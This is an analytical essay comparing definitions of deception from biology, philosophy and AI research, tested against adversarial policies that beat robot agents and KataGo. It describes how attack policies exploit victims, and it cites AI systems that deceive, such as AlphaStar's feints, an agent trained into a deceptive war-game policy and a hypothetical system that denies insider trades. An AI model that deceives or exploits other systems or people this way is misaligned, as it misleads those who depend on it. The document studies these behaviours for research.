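The Livingston cichlid, a fish of Lake Malawi, feigns death to attract small scavengers and then attacks them. Some passion flowers have structures that look like butterfly eggs, which *Heliconius* butterflies avoid. Artiga and Paternotte regard both as clear cases of deception, but neither involves a signal in the strict biological sense, because the victims' responses didn't evolve as responses to the mimic. They therefore define deception in terms of states rather than signals, so that it includes camouflage and feigned death as well as calls and flashes. Their definition can also cover moves on a Go board, which are closer to cues than to signals.

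Artiga and Paternotte leave benefit and harm out of their definition of deception because of white lies. People deceive each other out of kindness, sometimes at their own expense. They cite an experiment by Erat and Gneezy in which some participants told lies that cost them a little and helped someone else a lot. They also mention Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who limped after a fight, but only when his rival Nikkie was around. If the limp discouraged Nikkie from attacking, it looks like deception, even though nobody knows whether Nikkie lost anything by it.

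Artiga and Paternotte found no real animal that deceives others for the benefit of those deceived, so they invented examples. *Altruistic Deception* (Birch, 2019) gives a plausible real one. Adult pied babblers, birds of southern Africa, make a purring call when they bring food, and the chicks learn to associate the call with food. After a predator alarm, adults make the same call without food, and the fledglings follow them to safety.

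This sort of kindness can't occur in a zero-sum game. But the babbler example supports the view that whether something is deception depends on how the response comes about, not on who profits from it.

Birch nevertheless finds the functional definition too broad. Suppose a species has only one call for two situations. Skyrms counts such a call as misinformation, like the shared signal in the mating game. If the call's function is to produce that partial knowledge, the definition counts it as deceptive, although the caller is informing the others as well as it can. Artiga and Paternotte leave "misinformative" open, so they could avoid this result by requiring a loss of accuracy. Birch objects to that too, because the definition can then fail to count the firefly's signal as deceptive.

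Birch's alternative defines deception as strategic exploitation. A signal *S*, sent in state *X*, is deceptive if it meets these conditions:

- *S* elicits some behaviour *B* from the receiver.
- The receiver responds in this way because *B* benefits receivers in some other state *X′*, not because it benefits them in *X*, and *S* raises the probability of *X′* from the receiver's standpoint.
- Sending *S* in *X* is part of a strategy, which selection has maintained at least partly because of the payoffs that follow when receivers do *B* in *X*.

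This fits a frozen victim surprisingly well, since whatever KataGo does against the attacker, it does because that worked somewhere else. But for the same reason, a frozen victim automatically meets much of Birch's test. A player who learned to play rock against old opponents, and now loses to paper, is also doing something that used to work elsewhere. The clause about probability separates this player from the fledglings, because the opponent's paper doesn't make the player think that the old opponents are back.

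Birch also sets a weaker condition on selection, which must favour eliciting the response, whereas Artiga and Paternotte require it to favour the misinformation itself.

### Misleading without meaning to

At least one philosopher has extended the functional account to people, because even though people have intentions, they can systematically mislead each other without intending to. Women in Renaissance Italy, for example, used an extract of belladonna to widen their pupils because they thought wide pupils were beautiful. Wide pupils are plausibly attractive because pupils widen with sexual interest, so the extract would have given whoever was looking a false impression that the woman was interested in them. The women knew nothing of this mechanism. On the extended account they were being deceptive, because their behaviour had the function of misleading, but they were not being deceitful,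 which requires an intention to mislead.

Applying a functional definition to adversarial policies depends on separating a behaviour's function from its beneficial result. The predatory firefly's flash persists because it results in food, but its function is to mislead. Winning is likewise the result of an adversarial policy's moves, and their function is to mislead only if they win by misleading the victim.

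This definition counts a lot of ordinary behaviour as deceptive. A television presenter who wears make-up to look younger is deceptive under it, even if he thinks of the make-up as a professional requirement. Some readers will accept this, and others will think the definition is too wide.

### Definitions written for AI

Several definitions of AI deception are presented as functional, but usually in a weaker sense than Artiga and Paternotte's. In the weaker sense, a definition is functional if it classifies a behaviour by its effects, regardless of the system's mental states. Some of these definitions don't address whether anything selected the behaviour *for* those effects.

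Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, adapt a definition from the biologists Searcy and Nowicki. Deception occurs when a receiver registers something *Y* from a signaller, the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if *Y* meant *X*, and *X* is false. Searcy and Nowicki excluded withheld signals because competing animals have no reason to expect candour. Kenton and colleagues include them because people want an AI system to cooperate with them. They measure benefit by the system's training objective, as higher reward or lower loss, or by an objective inferred from how it behaves in unfamiliar conditions. An untrue statement that brings the system no benefit is therefore an error rather than deception. The definition doesn't consider the receiver's welfare, so a white lie counts as deception.

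Birch's objection to the original applies here too. An animal that flees at an alarm call is doing what would be appropriate if the call meant that poachers were coming in a 4x4. On that reading, the call is deceptive whenever the caller benefits and there are no poachers. The definition lacks a way to specify what *Y* means.

The problem is worse in Go. Suppose a beginner playing a professional leaves a doomed group undefended. The beginner has registered the professional's stones and responded in a way that would be appropriate if the group were safe. It isn't safe, and the professional benefits, so the definition counts the professional's ordinary move as deceptive. Kenton and colleagues were writing about systems that talk to people, where requiring a benefit excludes many errors. That requirement can't exclude them in a zero-sum game, because one player's error benefits the other.

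In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others to accomplish some outcome other than the truth. They don't require the system literally to have beliefs or goals, though they think there are good arguments that some systems do. They ask instead whether the behaviour forms a pattern that people would call deceptive in a human. Their examples include AlphaStar, a StarCraft program that sent troops to places it had no intention of attacking, and the poker program Pluribus, which bluffed people into folding.

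The phrase "other than the truth" excludes almost nothing in a game, where every player is trying to win. Whether an attack counts as deception therefore depends mainly on how the false belief is linked to the outcome, and Park and colleagues describe that link in different ways. In one place they describe false beliefs as a *means* to the outcome, so a victim's overconfidence would have to help cause its defeat. Elsewhere they require only that the false beliefs be "systematically related" to an outcome involved in training. An attack that always leaves the victim overconfident and always wins would satisfy the looser wording, even if the overconfidence contributed nothing to the win.

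The most formal of these definitions comes from a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*. At time *t* a signaller emits a signal $Y_t$, and the receiver forms a belief $X_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. The signal is deceptive if:

1. $A_t$ yields an actual or potential gain in utility for the signaller;
2. $A_t$ is a rational response to $X_t$, under some model of bounded rationality; and
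3. $X_t$ is out of line with the signaller's own belief, whether or not $X_t$ is false.

The third condition requires the signaller to have a belief, which is odd in a definition that is supposed to avoid mental states. It also leads to strange results. Suppose a dealer wrongly thinks a painting is a fake and sells it as genuine, so the buyer ends up with a true belief. On the traditional view the dealer tried to deceive the buyer and failed, but under this definition all three conditions hold. In Go, it is normal for two players to estimate the same position differently.

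Later in the survey, Chen and colleagues give a more useful way to tell deception from a language model's accidental falsehoods. They look for signals that become more likely as they benefit the signaller more, that recur reliably in similar contexts, and that change the receiver's beliefs and actions to the signaller's advantage. Any successful attacker will probably meet the first two criteria, since training reinforces whatever wins. Testing the third requires an experiment that intervenes on the signal and tracks the effects through the receiver's beliefs to its actions.

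Newer work is divided. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that use tools, defines deception by behaviour. A statement or other representation made to a user counts as deceptive if it materially misleads the user about the task, the agent's actions or their outcome. Graders judge this from the record of what the agent did, and make no claim about intent. Failing a task is not deceptive in itself, nor is repeating a corrupted tool result that the agent had no reason to suspect. This definition seems sensible for agents that report to people, but it is too narrow for games, where the attacker doesn't report to anyone.

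Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that no definition based on behaviour alone can identify a deceptive mechanism. He imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and won't admit it. This looks like deceit, but the system didn't choose concealment for its effect on anyone. He reserves "deceit" for an output that misrepresents what the system knows, where the system intends both to mislead and to achieve some objective.

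He also proposes a way to look for this. If a system prefers to deny trades that happened, which protects its gains, but doesn't admit to trades that never happened, which would gain it nothing, then the advantage of misleading is probably shaping its preference. A general tendency to say false things would produce both kinds of false statement.

The coin-flipper is a fair objection to judging deception from single cases. It is a weaker objection to Park and colleagues, who require a systematic pattern, and it doesn't apply to Artiga and Paternotte's account, because the coin-flipper's false reports were never selected for misleading.

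### Intention as a test of behaviour

Intention can be defined without appeal to private mental events. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define belief, intention and deception by how an agent acts and how it would act if things were different. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund restate these definitions and try them out in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023). The definitions apply to a structural causal game, a diagram in which arrows show the influences among chance events, decisions and payoffs.

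An agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it is false. An agent *intends* to cause an outcome if that outcome is what gives it sufficient reason to choose its policy over some alternative. Put as a test: if the outcome were going to happen anyway, would the agent be content to switch to the alternative? Then *S* deceives *T* about a proposition φ if:

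1. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision;
2. *T* has a false belief about φ; and
3. *S* does not believe φ.

Their main example is a small war game. A defender, *S*, is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. *S* knows its own strength and chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent, *T*, sees that choice but not *S*'s strength, and decides whether to attack. *T* earns 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. *S* earns 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

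In equilibrium *S* always defends, and *T* attacks only if it sees a retreat. The weak defender's payoffs explain why:

| Weak defender's choice | If *T* attacks only after a retreat | If *T* never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

All three conditions hold when *S* is weak and defends. *T* holds back, as it would if it had observed that *S* was strong, and it would have attacked if it had observed that *S* was weak. So *T* falsely believes that *S* is strong. *S* also intends *T*'s decision, which we can see by comparing its policy with the honest one of defending only when strong. If *T* were certain never to attack, a weak *S* would rather retreat and collect 3, so its only reason to defend is to prevent the attack. Finally, *S* doesn't believe that it is strong, because it defends whatever its strength and so doesn't respond to that proposition. For the same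 reason it doesn't count as believing that it is weak, which is strange because it has just observed its own weakness.

Yet *T* learns nothing from the defence. *S* defends whether it is strong or weak, so *T*'s probability that *S* is strong is 0.9 both before and after the move, and the information carried, $\log_2(0.9/0.9)$, is zero. By Skyrms's measure there is no misinformation and hence no deception. The weak defender withholds the retreat that would have revealed its weakness, so *T* continues to act on a belief that is usually right. The traditional definition can cover this case if it includes causing someone to persist in a false belief.

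Sahbane and colleagues also trained a defender by trial and error against a *T* with a fixed policy, which is how adversarial policies are trained. With nothing to discourage deception, the defender learned the deceptive policy. Their program for detecting deception checks every possible setting of the game, which they warn might be intractable for larger games.

As restated, the three conditions are too broad, because they count some exploitation as deception. Suppose a customer wrongly believes it is going to rain and wouldn't buy an umbrella otherwise. A shopkeeper who doesn't believe it will rain cuts the price of umbrellas to get the customer to buy one. This meets all three conditions: the shopkeeper intentionally causes the purchase, the customer acts on a false belief, and the shopkeeper doesn't share that belief. Yet the shopkeeper only profited from the belief and did nothing to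 produce or sustain it. The definition doesn't require the deceiver to contribute to the victim's error, and without that requirement it can't distinguish deceiving KataGo from exploiting a mistake it would have made anyway.

The test for belief is also hard to apply to Go. In the war game, the defender's strength is hidden, so one can ask what *T* would do if it observed that strength. In Go, KataGo already sees the whole board, so if it misjudges a group, there is no hidden fact to reveal to it. The test for intention is similarly hard to apply, because it compares the attacker's policy with an alternative and, unlike the war game, Go has no obvious honest policy to use as that alternative.

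*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) simplifies this definition to apply it to algorithms and drops the intention requirement. An algorithm is deceptive if its operation causes a target to accept a false proposition as true while the algorithm itself doesn't operate as though the proposition were true. To accept a proposition is to act as though it were true. This restores the missing connection, since the algorithm must cause the acceptance. But without intention or function, the definition can't distinguish a trick from a sound move that the opponent happens to misread.

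*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that deception can't be separated from mental states, because an agent with no beliefs can't really mislead anyone. But by its fairly relaxed standard, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing that belief helps predict what the system does. The mental and behavioural definitions are therefore closer than they appear, and a Go program might well qualify as having beliefs.

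### Four checks

The definitions differ mainly over four conditions, which can each be checked separately for a given attack. A definition may require the attack to reach the victim through what the victim observes, as a feint does and a shove doesn't. It may require the victim's evaluation to be false. It may require that training or evolution kept the behaviour because it misleads. And it may require the attacker to intend either the false belief or the decision that follows from it.

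| Definition | Route through what the victim observes | False evaluation | Selection for misleading | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional (Carson) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Traditional, with evidence (Mahon) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Artiga and Paternotte | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Birch | Yes | A false state gains probability | Only for eliciting the response | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | The response fits a falsehood | No | No |
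| Park and colleagues | No | Yes | Only a systematic pattern | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Differs from the signaller's belief | No | No |
| Ward and colleagues, as restated by Sahbane and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes, to cause the decision |
| Shkolnikov | Yes | No, the intent to mislead is enough | No | Yes |

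## Checking whether the attack works through what the victim observes

Several definitions count a feint as deception but not a shove, so it makes sense to check whether an attack works through what the victim observes before asking whether the victim has false beliefs. The robot games of Gleave and colleagues suit this check well, because an experimenter can blank out a robot's view of its opponent without changing the rest of the game.

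### An attacker that never stands up

The games run in a physics simulator. Another team had trained the victims by self-play, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion timesteps. You Shall Not Pass sets a humanoid runner against a humanoid blocker, and the runner wins by reaching the finish line. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids share a round arena, and a player wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen. Sumo Ants is the same contest with four-legged bodies. Each robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. It has no camera, so an attacker can't exploit a blurred or ambiguous image.

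In You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend, the attacker spends the game on the ground in a contorted position. The blocker in You Shall Not Pass wins 86 percent of games because the runner falls over without the blocker touching it.

That figure comes from the best of five training runs. Wu, Guo and colleagues repeated the method from eight random starting points in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and their attackers won just over half their games on average. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) got 51 percent in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*. A typical attacker of this kind therefore does only slightly better than a normal blocker, which wins 47 percent, although it is still strange that the attacker can do this while lying down.

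### Hiding the attacker from the runner

To find out how the collapsed blocker wins, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner. They replaced its readings of the blocker's joints with fixed values for a typical starting position, and changed nothing else. The masked runner still senses contact with its own body, so a blocker that wins by getting in the way or knocking the runner over should keep winning.

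| Blocker | Wins against a runner that sees it | Wins against a masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Seeing the blocker raises the runner's win rate by 31 percentage points when the blocker is normal and lowers it by 85 points when the blocker is adversarial. The attack therefore depends on the runner's observations of the blocker, and physical interference explains almost none of it. Gleave and colleagues note that an ideal Bayesian reasoner could not be harmed this way, because free information never has negative expected value for such a reasoner.

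Masking shows that the attack works through the victim's observations, but not how the network processes them. It also makes the attack harder to call deception. The masked runner has false information, since its inputs place the blocker at the starting position whatever the blocker is doing, yet it wins 99 percent of the time. The runner that loses has accurate readings. It could still draw a false conclusion from them, as a male firefly does from a real flash, but the error would have to arise in the network's processing.

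*Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test and added the strategy game StarCraft II. It used attackers trained by Gleave's method and by its own, which also rewards an attacker for lowering the victim's reward. The numbers are the percentage of games the victim won or tied, before and after masking.

| Game | Gleave's method | Guo's method |
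|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 45 → 97 | 14 → 94 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48 → 97 | 26 → 98 |
| Sumo Humans | 65 → 68 | 53 → 67 |
| Sumo Ants | 91 → 95 | 86 → 87 |
| StarCraft II | 64 → 98 | 2 → 24 |

The first two rows confirm the original result. In the Sumo Ants row, masking makes no difference because the attack doesn't depend on what the victim sees. Guo's attacker had learned to jump out of the arena, because the game is a draw under the rules if a player falls without having touched its opponent. The attacker exploits this rule to deny the victim a win, without misleading it.

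The results from Sumo Humans are harder to interpret. An attacker that lies down there loses at once, so Gleave's attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the arena. In 88 percent of games, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it. The attacker won only 62 and 45 percent of games against the other two victims, fewer than normal opponents did. Gleave and colleagues describe the effect of masking as similar across their games, but Guo's figures for Gleave's method hardly change when the victim is masked. The difference may come from the choice of victim, since Guo and colleagues picked the one that did best against the attack. Masking also deprives the victim of information it needs to wrestle, which could cancel out any gain from not seeing the attacker's posture.

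### Unfamiliar opponents don't usually win

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victim fails whenever it sees something new by using one opponent that moved at random and another that exerted no force. Both won less than 1 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, so a body lying on the ground isn't enough to make the victim fail; it has to lie there in a particular way.

In Kick and Defend, the random and lifeless goalkeepers won 30 to 50 percent of games against some kickers, so an attacker's wins depend less on careful optimisation than the same number of wins would in You Shall Not Pass. They may still depend on what the kicker sees. When Guo and colleagues masked the kicker's view of the attacker, the kicker nearly always scored or tied against a collapsed attacker, which suggests that a fallen attacker doesn't physically block many shots.

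The team also recorded the victims' activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes when choosing an action. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against a normal opponent, then used it to calculate how probable the activations from other games were. Activations were least probable in games against the attacker. But they were only slightly more probable against the random opponent, which almost never wins You Shall Not Pass, so unusual activations alone do not explain why the attack works.

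The attack's success may also depend on how many of the victim's observations the attacker controls. In sumo, the victim receives 24 numbers describing its opponent's joints when the players are humanoids and 15 when they are ants, and the attack works much less well with ants. Gleave and colleagues take this as support for the idea that controlling more inputs makes an attack more effective. But the players' bodies differ too, and a four-legged ant is presumably harder to topple than a two-legged humanoid.

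Retraining the runner against the collapsed blocker cut that blocker's win rate to around 10 percent. The researchers then trained new attackers against the retrained runner. These won at least as often as the first attacker had, but by lying down where the runner would trip over them. Only the victim had changed, not the training method or the reward, so we can't tell whether adversarial policies in general are deceptive from how they are trained. Tripping the runner is much more like shoving it than feinting, and masking would probably not protect the runner, because it would also trip over an obstacle it couldn't see.

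### An attacker that cannot touch its victim

In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) made contact impossible. Their robot earns points by carrying two boxes to a cart. A simulated human moves on the far side of a road that neither can cross, and the human's position does not affect the task. The robot receives the exact positions of everything in the scene.

Five robots trained alongside a human who took random steps, and then three attackers trained against each robot. The attackers cut a robot's average score by up to 126 percent. This put it below zero, which is possible because the robot loses a little for every step it takes. In a typical failure, the human loiters near a corner and the robot stops permanently on its way to the second box.

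The attacker cannot touch the robot, so it can affect the robot only through what the robot observes. The result also weakens the idea that these attacks need to control many inputs, because this attacker controls little more than its own two coordinates. An attacker trained against one robot often worked on others, and sometimes did more damage to them than the attackers trained specifically against them. All five robots had trained beside the same kind of random walker, which seldom strayed far, so their training may have had the same gap.

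Lim and Soh checked this by training robots beside a human who walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps at a time and so covered more ground. The effect disappeared, and no attacker brought any robot's average score below 5.27 out of a possible 6. The robots' networks still gave weight to the human's position, so the robots had not learned to ignore the human. Lim and Soh suspect that the robots had learned to respond correctly to a wider range of positions, but they did not establish the mechanism.

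Tests of some attacks on teams of cooperating agents lack a similar control. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a team may fail under such an attack simply because it has lost an ally.

### Reaching the victim in the normal way

If a surgeon gave you a false belief by putting something in your brain, it would seem odd to say that the surgeon had deceived you. Mahon argues that a deceiver must cause the false belief in a normal way. Artiga and Paternotte, who report this condition, think it also matters outside philosophy, because many parasites alter the nervous system of one host so that the next host will eat the first. Some *Microphallus* parasites, for example, make amphipods (small crustaceans) swim at the surface instead of near the bottom. Artiga and Paternotte don't add the condition to their own definition,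 but they say that a full theory might need it.

Unlike the parasite, the collapsed blocker acts from outside, through the same inputs as any other opponent, but those inputs may not affect the victim in the normal way. An observation can deceive the victim only if the victim treats it as evidence of something. Flashing lights, for example, can cause a seizure in a person with photosensitive epilepsy. The light enters through the eyes but doesn't deceive the person, because the seizure isn't a response to anything the light appeared to show.

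Biologists face a related problem when they distinguish mimicry from the exploitation of perceptual biases. A mimic resembles a particular model, and the victim mistakes it for that model, as *Heliconius* butterflies mistake parts of a passion flower for eggs. Exploiting a bias requires no model, since a flower may attract insects only because its colour or contrast strongly stimulates their eyes. In a 2009 review of such flowers, Martin Schaefer and Graeme Ruxton treated the two as different mechanisms but discussed both under the heading of deception.

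The line between deception and exploitation isn't always clear. The male water mite *Neumania papillator* trembles his legs, producing vibrations like those of swimming prey, and the female turns and clutches him. Heather Proctor found that hungry females did this more than well-fed ones. Biologists commonly describe the male as exploiting a response that evolved for hunting, but the female also mistakes him for prey.

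A victim can also be deceived without mistaking one thing for another. Artiga and Paternotte mention motion dazzle, in which markings lead a predator to misjudge an animal's speed and direction. The markings don't have to look like anything else, but the predator still forms a definite false estimate. These animals differ from the flashing light in that we can say what their victims get wrong.

### What would the runner have to believe?

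*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) describes robot failures that may involve a specific false proposition. The robots worked beside either a mirror or a non-reflective panel of the same shape, to separate the effect of the reflection from that of the obstacle. Between 50 and 87.5 percent of the failures specific to mirrors happened without the robot touching the mirror or the panel. One possible explanation is that the robots misjudged where their targets were. If so, the false proposition is that the object is where its reflection appears. Mirrors don't have the function of misleading robots, so this is error rather than deception, but it would have the false content that deception needs.

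A false belief is harder to attribute to the runner. The runner is unlikely to be wrong about where the blocker is, because its inputs give the blocker's exact position. It might falsely believe that its next step will keep it upright, but one could say the same of any robot that falls over, including one on ice, so this adds nothing to the fact that the runner fell.

The runner might also overestimate its chance of winning. Gleave and colleagues don't report the runner's estimate of that chance, but researchers could obtain one, at least for victims whose training produced a network that predicts future reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes a method by Casper and colleagues that gives the attacker the victim's value estimates during play. An experimenter with the same access could see whether the runner's estimate stays high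 while it loses its balance.

If the posture conveys no false proposition, it may simply disrupt the runner's control of its body without representing anything. Much of the evidence fits this explanation better. In Kick and Defend, the victim's activations vary more from moment to moment against the attacker than against a random opponent, at least in Gleave and colleagues' two-dimensional map of them. A consistent false belief would more naturally produce a consistent pattern, although distances in such maps only roughly reflect differences between activations.

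Jiang and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They looked for "critical" states, where a bad action is unusually harmful to the victim, and forced the victim to act at random in them. In You Shall Not Pass, this raised the victim's failure rate from 52 to 79 percent, while random actions in an equal number of randomly chosen states raised it only to 57 percent. Random actions don't depend on any belief about the opponent, so an attacker may only need to cause something like badly timed noise in the victim's actions to do this much damage.

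Their own attackers won 85 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass. These attackers earned extra reward for changing the victim's actions a lot while changing its observations very little, an objective similar to one Wu and colleagues had used earlier. A large reaction to a tiny change looks more like instability than inference from evidence, though this isn't conclusive, because a small movement can be strong evidence, as when a poker player's hand shakes. Gleave's attacker was also rewarded only for winning, so these results don't show how it worked.

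A robot can also act wrongly even when its predictions are right. *BadWAM* (2026) studies attacks on models that predict both what will happen and what the robot should do, and its subtitle says that such models "dream right but act wrong." The attacks alter the camera images, which an adversarial policy can't do, but they suggest that a bad action is poor evidence of a false belief, even in a system that makes explicit predictions.

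Researchers could test the alternatives more directly by training a simple program to predict the blocker's next move from the runner's activations in normal games, then applying it while the runner faces the collapsed blocker. If the program's output were consistently "the blocker is charging from the left", and a real charge from the left made the runner stumble in the same way, the posture would misrepresent something specific. Inconsistent outputs would support disruption, though the program might also fail because the activations were unlike those it was trained on.

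### Which definitions are met

If the posture only disrupts the victim's control of its movements, most of the definitions classify the attack as exploitation without deception. Carson's and Mahon's definitions require a false belief, and Artiga and Paternotte's requires a misinformative state. Chen and colleagues require the victim's action to be a rational response to what it believes, and falling over isn't a rational response to any belief about a blocker. Birch's definition requires another situation in which the victim's response would have benefited it, and nobody has identified one in which a runner benefits from collapsing.

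The definition Kenton and colleagues use is the exception, for the same reason that it counts a professional's ordinary Go move as deceptive. Lim and Soh's robot stops when a human loiters in the corner. Stopping would be appropriate if the loitering meant the path ahead was blocked, but the path isn't blocked, so the robot's failure counts as deception if it benefits the attacker.

If the posture does misrepresent something, it could count as deception under Birch's definition or Artiga and Paternotte's, depending on why training kept the posture. The traditional definitions would still require an intention.

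Of the robot attackers, the kneeling sumo wrestler seems the most likely to give its victim a false belief. The victim charges as though that would topple its opponent, which would be sensible if the opponent were standing but is disastrous when it kneels. However, Guo and colleagues found that masking made little difference in this game. If the victim charges and falls whether or not it sees the kneeling, the posture hasn't caused a false belief, and the attacker is merely using a stable position to exploit a mistake the victim would have made anyway.

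## Checking whether the victim's evaluation is false

The robot experiments left no record of what the runner expected, so it is hard to say whether the collapsed blocker misled it. KataGo is easier to examine because the researchers recorded its estimates in the games it lost to the two Go attackers.

But a player can be right to expect a win and still lose. *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Shin's estimated chance of winning briefly passed 99 percent in the first game of his handicap match against KataGo. He then made a critical error in one corner and lost. The estimate may well have been correct for the position. KataGo's 99 percent estimate could be correct in the same way, so we need to know what, if anything, it was wrong about, and from which move.

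In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes its stones off the board. Either player may pass, and the game ends when both pass in succession. Each player then scores the points their stones occupy and the empty points they surround.

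### The pass attack

The pass attacker settles in one corner and scatters a few weak stones across the rest of the board, which it leaves to KataGo. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones. Human players wouldn't need to, because at the end of a game they agree which stones are dead, meaning that their owner could not save them, and remove them before counting. Wang and colleagues used Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a program count the board automatically. Under these rules an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones, so the scattered stones cancel much of KataGo's territory while they remain on the board. KataGo passes without capturing them. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game, and wins on the points from its corner.

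Wang and colleagues studied 250 games between this attacker and KataGo without search. KataGo passed and lost in 247 games and won the other three, in which it did not pass. In every game, its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent after its last move, although it won only 1.2 percent of the games. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.26, an error of about 221 points on a board with 361.

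KataGo's estimate became false when it passed, which was its last move in the lost games. Before the pass, the estimate was correct about the position. *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, concedes that KataGo's prediction is right "in a way", because capturing the stray stones would have brought a decisive victory. After the pass, the attacker could win at once by passing, but KataGo's estimate was still above 99.5 percent.

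However, the estimate that Wang and colleagues recorded did not cause the pass. It came afterwards, and without search KataGo chooses its moves using only the policy head, not the value head. The two heads share most of one network, and the policy head was trained to imitate searches that used value estimates, so a single misjudgement about passing may have caused both outputs. But the numbers show only that KataGo's evaluation was false. A definition that requires the false evaluation to cause the loss needs more evidence.

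### Counting the misinformation

Skyrms's measure compares a state's probability before and after a signal, so it needs a starting point. Wang and colleagues do not report KataGo's estimate at the start of these games. Assume that it was 0.5, which is reasonable for an even game in which White receives 6.5 points for moving second. The true state is that KataGo loses, and its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.005 or less:

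$$\log_2 \frac{0.005}{0.5} = \log_2 0.01 \approx -6.6 \text{ bits}$$

The probability of the false state, that KataGo wins, rises from 0.5 to 0.995, a gain of about 1 bit. (A probability that starts at one half can at most double, but it can shrink without limit.)

The answer depends on the starting point. If KataGo's estimated chance of losing had already fallen to 0.1 because its opponent was playing badly, the rest of the drop would be −4.3 bits. Some of the drop was correct, since KataGo did have the better position until it passed.

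We can avoid choosing a starting point by scoring the final estimates as forecasts. The logarithmic score charges a forecaster $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability they gave to what actually happened. KataGo's average charge over the 250 games was at least

$$0.988 \times \log_2 \frac{1}{0.005} \approx 7.6 \text{ bits}$$

A forecaster who answered "50 percent" every time would have paid 1 bit per game.

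### The cyclic attack

Kellin Pelrine's commentary on one game, which appears in the paper and in *Game analysis* on the project's website, shows how the cyclic attack usually goes. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The attacker opened so badly that by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent. According to Pelrine, a strong human in KataGo's place would also have had a large advantage.

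At move 20 the attacker began building a small square group that was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it stayed near the edges and let KataGo dominate the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helped it later, because KataGo tends to ignore enemy moves in areas where it is already strong. At move 74 the attacker started using its dead-looking stones in an encirclement, gradually surrounding KataGo's stones in the top left over more than 100 moves. Those stones had formed a ring around the attacker's small group. A ring dies like any other group when it runs out of liberties, and the attacker now had stones both inside and outside it. The attacker captured the ring, which someone who had played Go for only a few months might have seen how to save, and won by 83.5 points.

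In games like this KataGo's 99 percent estimate typically collapses late, often just one move before the capture. Sometimes it swings back and forth first. In another game, which *Game analysis* also describes, KataGo was White with 4,096 visits, and the attacker captured the ring at move 273. KataGo's estimates shortly before that were:

| Move | 248 | 250 | 254 | 266 | 268 | 272 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
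| Estimated chance of winning | 91% | under 1% | over 99% | under 1% | 99% | under 1% |

The swings came during a ko, a shape in which the players could recapture single stones from each other forever if the rules didn't make them play elsewhere first. A ko fight can change who is winning from one move to the next, so some of these swings may have been correct.

### When the estimate became false

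In the game Pelrine annotated, KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, and doing so would have won the game by a huge margin. The commentary attributes move 189 to the attacker in one place, but Black makes the odd-numbered moves and the diagram's caption marks where KataGo should have played instead, so the decisive mistake appears to have been KataGo's. Until then, KataGo was right to be confident about the position, but wrong about how it would play. From move 189 the position was lost, so a high estimate was false about the position too.

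Wang and colleagues measured the gap between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture, assuming that the attacker captured as fast as it could. The gap averaged 6.4 moves in 25 games against KataGo with relatively little search, and 8.4 moves in 25 games at ten million visits. The published games mostly last 300 moves or more, so in a typical game KataGo is wrong about the board for only a small part of the time that it is confident. The gap can be much longer. In one game that Pelrine played by hand against a KataGo-based bot, the ring was beyond saving by move 189, but the bot didn't resign until move 237.

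A single turning point is also a simplification. In *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, a LessWrong discussion, an experienced Go player points out that the attacker often reaches a winning position, blunders it away several times, and only then wins. The attacker seems to have learned that this particular victim won't punish those mistakes.

Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's estimates with the final results. In games that KataGo lost, the error was well above normal for most of the game and fell to near normal only 40 to 50 moves from the end. But the comparison counts an estimate that KataGo is winning as wrong if KataGo later lost, even if it was winning at that point, so the high error doesn't show that KataGo misjudged the board all that time.

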